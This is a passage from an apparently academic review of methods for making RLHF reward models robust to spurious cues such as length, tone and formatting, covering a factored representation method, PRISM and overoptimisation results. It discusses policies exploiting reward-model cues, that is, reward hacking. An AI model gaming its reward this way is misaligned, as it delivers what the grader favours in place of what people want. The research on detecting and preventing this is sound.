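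Both methods also rely on a list of suspected cues, such as length, tone and formatting. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge had a similar limitation, which matters more for a grader than for an ordinary classifier because a policy may find cues that are not on the list. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing a list in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method splits the model's internal representation of a response into two parts, computes the reward from one part only, and trains the other to carry no information about the reward. They report more accurate reward models and better policies in mathematics and dialogue. However, the method identifies the useful part by how well it predicts people's choices, and this criterion does not exclude length if length predicts those choices in the training data.

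A benchmark of fixed responses cannot show how well any of these repairs holds up when a policy is trained against the repaired reward model. The DynaCF experiments tested only the reward model. Ye and colleagues built policies with PRISM, using methods that included choosing the best of eight responses, and these policies won more comparisons than those built with other reward models while keeping their answers moderately long. But choosing the best of eight is weak optimisation, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments some declines in quality appeared only after much stronger optimisation.
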